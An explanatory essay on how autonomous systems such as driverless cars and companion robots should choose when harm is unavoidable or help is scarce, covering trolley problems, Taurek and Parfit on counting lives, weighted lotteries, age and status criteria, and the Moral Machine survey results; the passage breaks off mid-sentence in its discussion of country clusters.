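# How Autonomous Systems Should Choose When Harm Is Unavoidable or Help Is Scarce

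## Choosing who is harmed and who is helped

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but others include software that picks a hospital for an ambulance and robots that keep old people company. These systems rarely have to choose whom to favour, but sometimes two people's interests conflict and the system can protect or help only one of them, so its instructions determine which. How it should choose is a question for moral philosophy, engineering and law, and researchers have also asked the public in large surveys.

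Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail and it cannot avoid hitting one of two pedestrians ahead. In the philosopher Patrick Lin's version, which *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) repeats, the car must swerve into either an eight-year-old girl on the left or an 80-year-old grandmother on the right.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, describe a companion robot in a multigenerational home. It has time for one ten-minute session of emotional support before it shuts down for overnight maintenance, and two family members want it. One is a ten-year-old on the autism spectrum, in acute distress after a difficult day. The other is a grandparent in their seventies with mild dementia, who may spend the night agitated and confused. The robot cannot split the session, and nobody else is there to help.

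The car faces an *unavoidable-harm dilemma*, in which every available action harms someone and the car must choose who is harmed. The robot faces a *scarcity dilemma*. Several people need help and there is not enough for all of them, so the robot must choose who gets it, or who gets it first.

The two cases also differ in their stakes, since a pedestrian may die while the grandparent has a bad night. This difference is separate from the one between harming and not helping, though the two are easy to confuse because the famous car cases are fatal and the robot cases mostly are not. A hospital short of a life-saving drug faces a scarcity dilemma with fatal stakes, and a car that must clip one of two cyclists at low speed faces an unavoidable-harm dilemma with non-fatal ones. Non-fatal stakes also vary widely. In one of Ng and Kasneci's other scenarios, a ticket machine can spare either a celebrity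 or an ordinary traveller a 24-hour delay. In another, a hotel robot can clear one of two smoke-filled corridors while the guests in both risk permanent lung damage. Ng and Kasneci made these cases by changing the question from whom to spare to whom to help first, and they do not claim that fatal and non-fatal choices are morally equivalent.

### The trolley problem

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two choices between one life and five. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it onto one of two tracks, and it will kill either the five workmen on one track or the single workman on the other. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. In the second, a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled by this, even though one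 person would again die instead of five. Foot explained the difference by distinguishing what a person does from what a person allows to happen. We have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to aid them, and the negative duty is generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody either way, so the driver should do the least injury possible. The judge would have to injure someone in order to aid others, so comparing the number of lives does not settle what the judge should do.

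Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this answer with a case in which the driver faints after the brakes fail, and a passer-by standing next to a switch must choose. The passer-by can throw the switch, which kills one person, or leave it alone, which lets five die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the passer-by must not throw the switch, but Thomson thought it clear that the passer-by may. Thomson then had to explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor whose organs would save five patients. Thomson called this puzzle the "trolley problem", and philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that by 2008 Thomson had given up the judgement about the passer-by. The article *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that this change of mind was a mistake.

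The line between acting and letting something happen is harder to draw for a machine. Thomson noticed that a driver who runs down the five may do so by "just sitting there, doing nothing". A car that holds its lane does much the same, but it does so because somebody wrote software that keeps it there. Hübner and White (2018) observe in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car will react in some way to an unavoidable accident, whether its makers planned the reaction or it results from how the car drives in general. So a manufacturer cannot avoid involvement by writing no rule for such accidents. Swerving and staying on course may still differ morally. The car still looks more like Foot's driver than Thomson's passer-by, because the car itself will hit someone. The companion robot injures neither the child nor the grandparent, but when it attends to one, it lets the other's distress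 continue.

### How a program differs from a driver

A driver whose brakes fail has only a moment to react, under great stress. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) contrasts this with a computer, which reads its sensors during the emergency but applies logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. The difference also matters in law. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) discusses the ancient case of two shipwrecked sailors and a plank that can carry only one of them. The sailor who arrives late pushes the other off. German law treats this killing as wrong but does not punish it, because it would be too much to demand that a person drown. But on the prevailing view among German lawyers, the excuse covers only a decision by the person whose own life is at stake, so it would not cover a programmer writing the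 logic in advance. The paper suggests that accidents which designers can think through beforehand may need new rules of their own.

Every car in a fleet also runs the same program, so a manufacturer who programs the cars to spare a child and hit an old man makes that choice for everyone who walks near them, whereas a driver makes it only once. Jaques (2019) writes in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," and she judges a rule by the kind of world it would create. If the cars in a supermarket car park all protected children at the expense of the old, children could run about as they liked, but elderly people could no longer safely go shopping. A rule of swerving on to the pavement to spare anyone in the road is no better, because everyone would then be safer walking in the road.

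The car park example is far-fetched because it assumes that cars constantly run out of room to brake. If such moments are rare, the added danger to any one old person is small. But the danger still falls on the same group every time, so that part of the argument holds. It applies more easily when help is scarce. A companion robot that always goes to the child first leaves the grandparent alone every night that both call. Jaques would rather change the surroundings, with guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines, and suspects that choosing at random is the fairest way to settle the remaining cases.

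Then there is the matter of what the machine knows. In the trolley cases the outcomes are certain, because the philosopher says so. Goodall's own example has a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus drifts into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, which means a severe crash for itself alone. It can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus corrects its course, an unlikely event, and otherwise ends in a severe crash for both. Goodall offers a primitive formula for comparing the paths:

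f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

For each path X, the computer multiplies the severity s of each possible outcome x by that outcome's probability P, adds up the results, and chooses the path with the lowest total. In an invented example, a severe crash for both vehicles has a severity of 10, the head-on crash 6 and a clean escape 0. If the bus has a 10 per cent chance of correcting itself, squeezing past scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the head-on crash is better. If a severe crash for the car's passengers alone is rated 5, the car drives off the bridge instead, but if it is rated 7, the car hits the bus. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity scores the hardest part morally, and asks whether it should matter if the bus is empty or has children on it.

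Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* stresses that a car on a real road makes a sequence of decisions as the scene changes. Each decision distributes some danger. Goodall writes in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) that the vehicle, or its programmer in advance, must decide how much risk to accept for itself and how much for the vehicles beside it.

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids question the analogy between trolley cases and real crashes. They object that trolley cases leave out uncertainty, and that philosophers tell their students to set aside legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can do after a real crash. Others doubt that such crashes will happen at all. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports a reply by the philosopher Geoff Keeling, who compares the cases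 to the ideal gas law. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but physicists still learn from it. The reply seems right but limited, because an idealised case can show whether a person thinks age should count, but not how much it should count when the car estimates a 60 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a child.

### Facts about people and facts about the situation

The machine's instructions may refer to two kinds of fact. *Personal features* are facts about the people affected, such as age, gender, fitness or social status. *Structural features* are facts about the situation, such as how many people are on each side or whether the car must swerve. The tram driver's choice between five people and one is purely structural, while Lin's girl and grandmother differ only in age, a personal feature. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) gives a rescue case in which the two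 kinds of feature conflict. A system must either attend first to a wounded adult with a better chance of recovery or attend first to children, whatever their condition. The chance of recovery is hard to classify because it describes a person's body but also predicts what the help will achieve.

Fault is also hard to classify. Crossing against the light is an action, not a trait like age or a fact about the layout of the road. Philosophers who reject any weighing of age or status may still think that someone who recklessly created a danger should bear more of it.

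The distinction matters partly because many people find it repugnant for a machine to rank human beings, and partly because machines may be unable to do it. Hölzer reports that current driving systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Status is the hardest to judge because, as Jaques remarks, some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear expensive suits. A system may also treat people unequally without being designed to. Children, for example, are harder for sensors to detect because they are small. A home robot can distinguish people by age more easily, since its owners can tell it how old each person is.

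### What people say, what machines do and what they ought to do

Arguments about these cases often mix up three questions that need different evidence. Researchers can survey people to learn what they say a machine should do, and can run machines to observe what the machines actually do. Deciding what machines ought to do requires moral argument, because data alone cannot settle the question.

Designers' intentions are not a reliable guide to how a machine will behave. Nallur discusses a small humanoid robot programmed to predict the consequences of its actions and avoid harm to people, and warns that a single coding error could reverse its priorities. Nallur also finds that engineers commonly test such machines on trolley-style dilemmas and count a particular answer as success. Such a test can show that the machine follows its instructions, but the engineers have assumed that those instructions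 are good.

There is more disagreement about whether public opinion shows what is right. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that some people regard the answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars, as mere sociology, while others want to program cars from them. The philosopher John Harris compares the second idea to finding out whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. Paulo and colleagues think Harris goes too far. They say that majorities can be wrong but so can philosophers, and that studies have not shown that professional training protects moral judgement from the effects of question order or wording. The researchers behind the Moral Machine argue more practically that if citizens reject the way driverless cars settle these dilemmas, they will not use the cars and will lose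 whatever safety they offer. That is a good reason to find out what the public thinks, but not much of a reason to believe the public is right.

Surveys collect *stated preferences*, which are what people say should happen in a hypothetical case rather than what they do in a real one. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed Americans on an online marketplace for small jobs and paid them 25 cents each. According to Nyholm's summary of this line of research, people wanted other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to protect its occupants. Both answers may be sincere, but unlike a car buyer, the respondents did not have to live with either choice.

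Many of these studies also use a *forced choice*, a question that allows only two answers, one for each person or group, with no option to treat them alike. Paulo and colleagues give an example in the style of the Moral Machine, in which a car will kill a child if it stays on course and two women if it swerves. Ng and Kasneci put the same kind of question to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which had to answer A for the child or B for the grandparent. By varying age, number and other features over many pairs, researchers can work out how much each feature shifts the choice. But a respondent who thinks the car should ignore age still has to choose, and if they choose to save the child, their answer counts as a preference for saving the young.

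## A drug that can save one person or five

One way to treat people alike is to toss a coin between them. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) defended doing this even when one person is on one side and five are on the other. In his example, which he took from Foot, someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each.

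This is a scarcity dilemma with fatal stakes, and the two sides differ only in a structural feature, the number of people. Most people think the drug's owner should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance of living, and would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

### Why Taurek would toss a coin

If David is the owner's friend and the five are strangers, many people think the owner may give David the drug. But if the owner had a duty to save the five, liking David better could hardly cancel it. An army doctor, for example, may not give a foreign friend the medicine that five dying soldiers need. Taurek concludes that an owner without a special obligation like the doctor's never had a duty to save the five.

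Suppose David owns the drug. Surely he may keep it. If the five tell him that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each outcome is worse for those who die in it, and Taurek cannot make sense of a further badness that is not bad for anyone in particular. If David is allowed to prefer his own survival, Taurek adds, someone else is allowed to prefer it too.

Both arguments depend on Taurek's claim that different people's losses can't be added together. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. With people, he cares about what each person stands to lose. None of the five would lose more than David would, and nobody suffers all five deaths. Similarly, if many people each have a mild headache, none of them experiences a migraine.

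Taurek also discusses a harder case, in which a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south, and a coastguard captain has the only ship. Most people would be outraged if the captain tossed a coin. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he bases that duty on an agreement among the islanders, who share the ship. If none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, a policy of rescuing the larger group gives each of them the best chance. The argument fails if the same few people always live in the south, because they know beforehand that the captain will leave them behind.

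This concession is broader than it seems, because cases like the privately owned drug are unusual. Hospitals and ambulance services are also shared, and most people cannot predict which side of a shortage they will be on.

### Whether more lives count for more

Parfit (1978) answered these arguments in *Innumerate Ethics*. David may keep his drug because the life at stake is his own, and a bystander does not have that reason. Perhaps a person may refuse to give up an arm to save a stranger's life. But someone who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without sacrificing anything, ought to save the life. Taurek denied even this, and Parfit could think of nobody else who held his view. Parfit answered the argument from friendship similarly. Losing a loved one is terrible, and morality may excuse people from bearing that loss without excusing those who would not suffer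 it.

Parfit starts with a single life to argue that suffering can be added across people. A person can sensibly judge that having fifty headaches would be worse than having one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, the total suffering is about the same. None of them feels all of it, but the person with fifty headaches doesn't feel them all at once either. Parfit concludes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

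Taurek also claimed that equality supports his view. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, uses an analogy with voting to argue that equality favours neither side. Under majority rule the option with more votes wins, and under unanimity rule every voter has a veto. Both rules treat voters equally, since swapping the names of two voters never changes the result. However, one extra vote always breaks a tie under majority rule but need not under unanimity rule. Saving the larger group resembles majority rule, and Taurek's permission to save either group resembles unanimity rule.

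This seems right, and it applies to *impartiality* in general, which means deciding without regard to personal features. An impartial owner cannot choose David for his intelligence, but may still toss a coin or save the five. To choose between these options, the owner also needs a *decision rule*, an instruction for which action to take.

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without adding up losses. Suppose that only David and Ann need the drug, and their equal claims result in a tie. Now suppose that Ben can be saved along with Ann. If the owner still tosses a coin, Ben's presence makes no difference to the decision. Scanlon thought Ben could reasonably complain that the owner was not giving his life the same significance as the others'. He concluded that Ben's claim must break the tie.

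Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, replies that Ben does make a difference under Taurek's view, because an owner who saves Ann must now save Ben too. Doggett also describes a case in which Fred and George are dying and the medicine can save only one of them. George needs slightly less of it, and the remainder would save Helga's finger. If any additional claim breaks a tie, the owner must save George and let Fred die because of Helga's finger. Kamm agreed that Fred should not lose his chance of survival over a finger, but then Kamm needs to explain why an additional life can break the tie when a finger cannot.

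Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also objects that the members of the larger group have the same complaint whether there are two of them or a billion, although the case for saving a billion seems far stronger. Scanlon later said that he had found this part of his book the least satisfactory. Parfit's plain addition easily accounts for the difference between two and a billion, but it has problems when the harms on one side are small.

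### Weighted lotteries

Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that even if numbers matter, it does not follow that one must always save the larger group. For example, a weighted lottery gives each group a chance in proportion to its size, so David has a one in six chance of being saved and the five have a five in six chance.

Adams (2020) explains in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* how the philosopher Jens Timmermann reaches the same odds differently. The owner draws one of the six names. If it is David's, he gets all of the drug. If it belongs to one of the five, that person gets a fifth of the drug, and the owner must use the rest to save the other four.

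| Decision rule | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |

The last figure comes from 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1. Giving David one chance in six therefore saves, on average, two-thirds of a life less than simply giving the drug to the five.

Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, points out that each person added to either group changes the odds in a weighted lottery. The odds are 50 to 50 with one person against one, about 67 to 33 with two against one, and 75 to 25 with three against one. If someone then joins the single person, the odds become 60 to 40, whereas a rule of saving the larger group would still save the three.

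Scanlon objected that there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" with a lottery. Saunders takes this to assume that luck has already determined who is in which group. Suppose six people catch the disease and it is pure luck which of them needs the full dose. Before they know who that is, a rule of saving the five gives each of them a 5/6 (83 per cent) chance of survival. A weighted lottery gives each of them (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 72 per cent, so all six would do better under the rule. But a fisherman who always sails alone, in waters where the others always sail together, never had a chance of being in the larger group. He has the same complaint as Taurek's southerners. Saunders allows that even the fisherman might accept the rule for society as a whole, since he could be in the larger group when a building catches fire.

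Adams objects to weighted lotteries using a case in which information changes. John, a swimmer, sees one person stranded on a rock and two on another, and can reach only one rock. He holds a weighted lottery and the single person wins. On the way he notices a third person on the other rock, so he holds a new lottery at odds of one to three, and the larger group wins. Then he notices one more person on each rock. The odds are now two to four, the same as in the first lottery, so Adams argues that John must honour its result and turn back. One extra person on each side has reversed his duty, though neither matters more than the other. Timmermann's version, which draws individual names, avoids this because the newcomers' names were not in the first draw, so John would have to draw again. The objection therefore counts only against setting the odds by group size alone, and David may still have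 a claim to some chance.

When any user of a shared service could end up in either the larger or the smaller group, saving the larger group gives everyone the best chance of being saved. The case for a lottery is stronger when the same people would otherwise lose every time.

### Age

Under these rules, it does not matter who the six people are. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, states the usual assumptions that all are strangers to the rescuer, none deserves to live more than another, and none is responsible for being in danger. In real shortages, people differ in many ways.

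Suppose David is 20 and can expect sixty more years, while the five are 80 and can expect eight years each. Giving the drug to the five saves more lives but fewer years of life, forty rather than sixty. Health economists often adjust such counts for quality of life by using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. The term was still new in British medicine when Lockwood (1988) discussed it in *Quality of Life and Resource Allocation*.

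The *fair innings* argument, which John Harris discussed in *The Value of Life* (1985), also tends to favour the young, but on the basis of the years people have already had. On this view, everyone should have a chance to reach a normal lifespan, say seventy years, and any years beyond that are a bonus. If the drug would give a 25-year-old five more years and a 75-year-old ten, the fair innings argument favours the younger patient, even though a count of life-years favours the older one.

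Parfit offers some support for taking people's pasts into account. He argues that people who suffered agony yesterday have a stronger claim to be spared pain today, because fairness concerns whose whole life goes worst. He was writing about pain, but the reasoning extends naturally to years of life, since someone who dies at 25 has had fewer of them than someone who dies at 75.

A fixed span is hard to defend at its edge, though, because it treats a patient of 69 differently from one of 71. Without one, the argument becomes "youngest first", which puts a newborn ahead of a 20-year-old, and many people reject that. Harris also set out a more basic objection. Everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and nobody knows how long that will be. On this view, choosing the younger patient is age discrimination.

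The bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel (2009) answer the charge in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions*. People pass through different ages but do not usually change race or sex, so a rule that favours 20-year-olds over 70-year-olds helps a person at one time and disadvantages the same person later. This is a good reply for a rule that has been in force throughout people's lives, but if a hospital adopts the rule tomorrow, its 70-year-old patients lose without ever having gained. The reply also does not justify using life-years to choose between people of the same age, because someone born with a life-shortening condition is at a disadvantage at every age.

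### Status and usefulness

Taurek imagines his islanders giving places on the ship first to medical researchers, powerful managers and people with IQs over 120. He thinks this policy plainly fails to show equal concern for everyone's survival. It ranks people by social worth, placing a manager's life above a labourer's.

A nurse in an epidemic can have priority for a different reason. Suppose there is one course of the drug left, and a nurse and a shop assistant both need it. The nurse would be back on the ward within a week and would keep ten other patients alive. Treating the nurse would save eleven people, and the nurse has priority only because of the ten patients. The nurse loses that priority if they would recover too late to help or if a colleague can cover their shifts. A cleaner has the same priority if the ward would have to close without them, but a distinguished surgeon with no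 role in the epidemic does not. Some proposals for the COVID-19 pandemic used health-worker status only as a tiebreaker between patients who were otherwise equal.

This argument depends on counting the lives a nurse would go on to save, so anyone who refuses to weigh five lives against one will find it hard to use. Taurek could perhaps reach the same result through an agreement made in advance, since a rule that keeps nurses working improves everyone's chances. But Muñoz suggests that Taurek's complaint about status may rest on the idea that a person's claim to rescue should not depend on indirect effects, such as medical research the person might go on to do. That would also rule out priority for the nurse. The two cases still differ in practice, because the nurse's patients are on the ward this week and the discoveries may never come. Even so, the people who draw up priority lists have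 an obvious temptation to classify themselves as essential.

### Fault

Suppose there was enough of the drug for all six until David got drunk and dropped half of it. The five can now say that David caused the shortage and should be the one to go without. This is a further reason, based on desert, which depends on what people have done rather than on how much they stand to lose. The reason is weaker if David caught the disease by ignoring a warning, since he did not reduce anyone else's supply. If he once committed a fraud unrelated to the drug, it is hard to see why the owner should consider it.

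Counting lives is compatible with caring about what people deserve. Parfit himself says that a pain is an evil "if undeserved". But people who agree that fault matters may disagree about how much. Suppose the five dropped the bottle together and David is innocent. The owner should still save the five if fault only breaks ties, but should save David if careless people forfeit their claims. Forfeiture seems far too harsh here, because no court would punish clumsiness with death. A rescuer also rarely has the time or evidence to find out who was to blame.

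### Allocation principles and their conflicts

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel sort the principles that hospitals and governments use into four pairs. A lottery and "first come, first served" are meant to treat people equally. "Sickest first" and "youngest first" favour the worst off. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years are both meant to produce the greatest total benefit. The last pair gives priority to people who will be useful to society and to people who have been useful, such as past organ donors.

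Each principle can produce bad results when used alone. "First come, first served" favours people who hear about a treatment early and can travel to it, even though it looks neutral. "Sickest first" may give the drug to somebody who will die soon anyway, while a patient who could have recovered gets worse. A lottery could give the only dose to a 90-year-old with a week to live. Systems for allocating donor kidneys therefore combine several considerations in one score.

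Persad and his co-authors propose their own combination, the "complete lives" system. It gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, but also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved. It uses lotteries between roughly equal patients and considers patients' usefulness in public health emergencies. Priority is highest between about 15 and 40 and lower for infants because, they argue, adolescents have already received years of care and education that an early death would waste. Counting this past investment avoids putting newborns first, but it was not part of the fair innings argument. Someone must still decide how many extra lives would justify passing over a younger patient.

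### Many smaller harms against one death

In all these cases everyone faced death. Suppose instead that the drug can either save one life or cure many people of something less serious. If benefits simply add up, enough minor cures must outweigh the life. In 1990 officials in Oregon ranked treatments for the state's Medicaid programme by cost-effectiveness, and tooth capping ranked above surgery for appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal. After an outcry, the state withdrew the list.

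In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve consider a very mild ailment that deprives a person of one-thousandth of a QALY a year from the age of 20 until death at 80, or 0.06 QALYs in all. Someone who dies at 20 instead of living in good health to 80 loses 60 QALYs. Under standard cost-effectiveness analysis, a thousand cases of the ailment therefore equal one death. A Norwegian proposal to give triple weight to people with large health burdens raises that number to three thousand, but enough cases of the ailment would still outweigh a death.

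*Limited aggregation* is the view that many substantial harms, perhaps cases of paraplegia, can together outweigh one death, but no number of trivial harms, such as headaches, can. In Scanlon's terms, a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it.

One version of the view sets an absolute threshold and gives strict priority to harms that stand in the way of a good life. Voorhoeve's version compares each person's claim with the strongest competing claim. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. Claims that are too weak relative to the strongest are set aside, and the decision-maker adds up the rest. The Netherlands uses a fixed cut-off when it judges whether treatments are cost-effective. A burden below 0.1 QALY a year gives no claim to public money that could pay for life-saving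 care. Above that line, the state will pay more per QALY for more severe conditions.

Zhang objects that Scanlon never explains what makes one harm relevant to another. Chains of comparisons pose another problem. If enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, enough lost fingers outweigh a case of paraplegia, and enough headaches outweigh a lost finger, then enough headaches seem to outweigh a death. A supporter of limited aggregation has to reject that conclusion while accepting each step. Parfit suspected that the intuition behind such views is really concern for whoever is worst off. He asks whether one should save a single arthritic person from blindness rather than any number of blind people from arthritis. Blindness may be the greater harm, but the arthritic person, if not saved, would end up no worse off than the blind people would if they were not saved, so the case for ignoring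 numbers looks much weaker.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve surveyed a British online panel and analysed the answers of 389 people. Respondents chose between curing 100 people of a fatal disease and curing 100 of a milder condition, or gave the two programmes equal priority. Those who chose the fatal disease then said how many people, if any, would have to be cured of the milder condition for the two programmes to have equal priority. 71 per cent of respondents said that no number would be enough when the milder condition was a fungal nail infection, compared with 13 per cent when it was paraplegia.

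Between a quarter and a third of respondents gave answers to both questions that fit limited aggregation, and only 10 to 12 per cent gave answers that fit unlimited adding. But the answers of 44 per cent fit none of the theories, mostly because these respondents gave equal priority to curing 100 people of a fatal disease and curing 100 of paraplegia. They may have thought that everyone in serious need deserves equal access to treatment, or they may have been avoiding an unpleasant choice. The survey is better evidence against unlimited adding than for any particular alternative.

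Limited aggregation affects how much of the argument applies to non-fatal choices. On Voorhoeve's version, a headache has no weight against a death but may have some against a migraine. A consideration too small to decide who lives may therefore properly decide who gets a painkiller first. With an absolute threshold, a minor harm never outweighs a major one, but minor harms can still be weighed against each other.

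Arguments about age are weaker when no one's life is at stake. A 20-year-old loses far more years by dying than an 80-year-old does, but both lose the same night's sleep to an untreated toothache. Treating the younger patient first then saves no extra years of life, and neither patient is being denied a fair share of life. Lotteries also matter less, because whoever waits tonight can go first tomorrow.

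## The Moral Machine survey of driverless car choices

Taurek thought David could keep his own drug even though five other people would die without it. The buyer of a driverless car might likewise think it permissible to refuse a car that would crash into a wall and kill its passenger to avoid ten pedestrians. In 2015 the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about such cars in six online surveys, which they reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (*Science*, 2016).

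### Approving of a car and buying it

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), respondents' median answer for how manufacturers should program cars was 85. But in the second survey, of 451 people, approval of the sacrifice averaged 23 per cent when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of pedestrians.

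The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying. In the third survey, 259 people considered a car carrying themselves and another person. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, even with a relative on board. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale of 1 to 100, the median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different kinds of programming. The car that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

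The researchers call this a social dilemma because each buyer is tempted to let other people make the sacrifice. A government could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise deaths. But in the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

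The law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year. Driverless cars would prevent 900 of them, and a rule of sacrificing passengers would prevent another five. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, it would take 180 years to make up for the 900 lives lost. These figures are invented, but a delay would affect every journey, including the vast majority in which the rule would never apply.

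The questions made respondents think about dying in the car, whereas a real customer might think more about the price. The researchers also warned that these were early attitudes to a new technology and might not last. Still, the same people gave both ratings in the third survey, so an unusual sample can't easily explain why the ratings differed.

### The Moral Machine website

These surveys varied how many people would die and whether they were inside the car, but not their age or wealth. To study such features, the three researchers and several colleagues built a website called the Moral Machine. It opened in June 2016 and eventually offered ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

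Each scenario shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. Users cannot ask for equal treatment. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a baby in a pushchair, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal and a dog.

A session consists of 13 scenarios. Twelve of them test six factors, with two scenarios for each:

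- humans or pets
- more characters or fewer
- younger or older people
- women or men
- fit or large people
- people of higher or lower social status

The thirteenth scenario is entirely random. The software varies three more factors throughout the session: which group the car will hit if it stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible scenarios, not counting the entirely random ones.

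No one could answer more than a tiny fraction of these dilemmas, but the survey varies them at random, so researchers can separate the effects of different factors. In the survey, for example, old people cross on a red light as often as children do, so the traffic light cannot explain why users spare children more often.

To test the effect of number, the software puts the same characters on both sides and then adds between one and four more to one side. For example, the choice might be between a man and a man with two women. This is close to Scanlon's case, in which the owner can save either David or both Ann and Ben. The added characters can be of any type, even cats, so the larger group does not always contain more people.

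Awad and colleagues measured the effect of social status by comparing executives with homeless people. The scenarios also included doctors, pregnant women and criminals, but the researchers left them out of the main status result to make it easier to interpret. They stressed that they did not endorse valuing some people above others. Even this simpler comparison does not show users' motives. Those who spared the executive may have admired success, expected the executive to live longer or disliked homeless people. An executive is not especially useful in a road accident, so the argument for treating a nurse first in an epidemic does not apply.

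### What an effect of 0.49 means

For each factor, the researchers calculated an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, the AMCE was 0.49:

P(young) − P(old) = 0.49

P(young) + P(old) = 1

The second equation holds because each respondent had to spare exactly one of the two groups. Adding the equations gives 2 × P(young) = 1.49, so when a young group faced an old one, respondents spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the old about 25.5 per cent. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and 1 would mean that respondents always spared the young. An adult counts as young when compared with an elderly person and as old when compared with a child.

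The effect for number was 0.51, so respondents spared the larger group about 75.5 per cent of the time. Only the preference for humans over pets was stronger, at 0.58. Status came fifth, behind crossing legally. In most countries the status effect was roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so respondents spared executives over homeless people about 60 to 75 per cent of the time. The preferences for fit people, for women, and for pedestrians over passengers were weaker still. The weakest preference, at 0.06, was for staying on course. Respondents chose this about 53 per cent of the time, so the distinction between acting and letting something happen, which was so important to Foot, hardly affected their answers.

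The researchers also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult in the random scenarios. Respondents spared babies, girls, boys and pregnant women most often. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing an adult. Respondents spared cats least often, and criminals ranked second to last, below dogs.

Researchers still use these results as a standard of comparison. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures how far language models' choices are from them. But the size of an AMCE depends partly on the scenarios. In the main analysis, every age scenario put a younger group against an older one. If half of them had instead put two groups of the same age against each other, respondents would necessarily have spared the groups in those scenarios half the time on average. The overall figure for the young would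 have been the average of 74.5 and 50, or 62.25 per cent, and the figure for the old 37.75 per cent. The effect would have fallen from 0.49 to about 0.245, even though respondents' preferences were the same.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement. They expected such a change to halve five of the effects, including those for age and status, leave the effect for number unchanged, and increase those for swerving, legality and being a passenger. The ranking of the nine factors therefore depends partly on the design. This problem does not affect the finding that about three-quarters of choices favoured the young when the choice was directly between young and old.

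### Three groups of countries

The researchers used internet addresses to work out where users were. They calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then converted each effect into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a country is above or below the average for all the countries. This gives all nine factors a comparable scale. The distance between countries a and b is then

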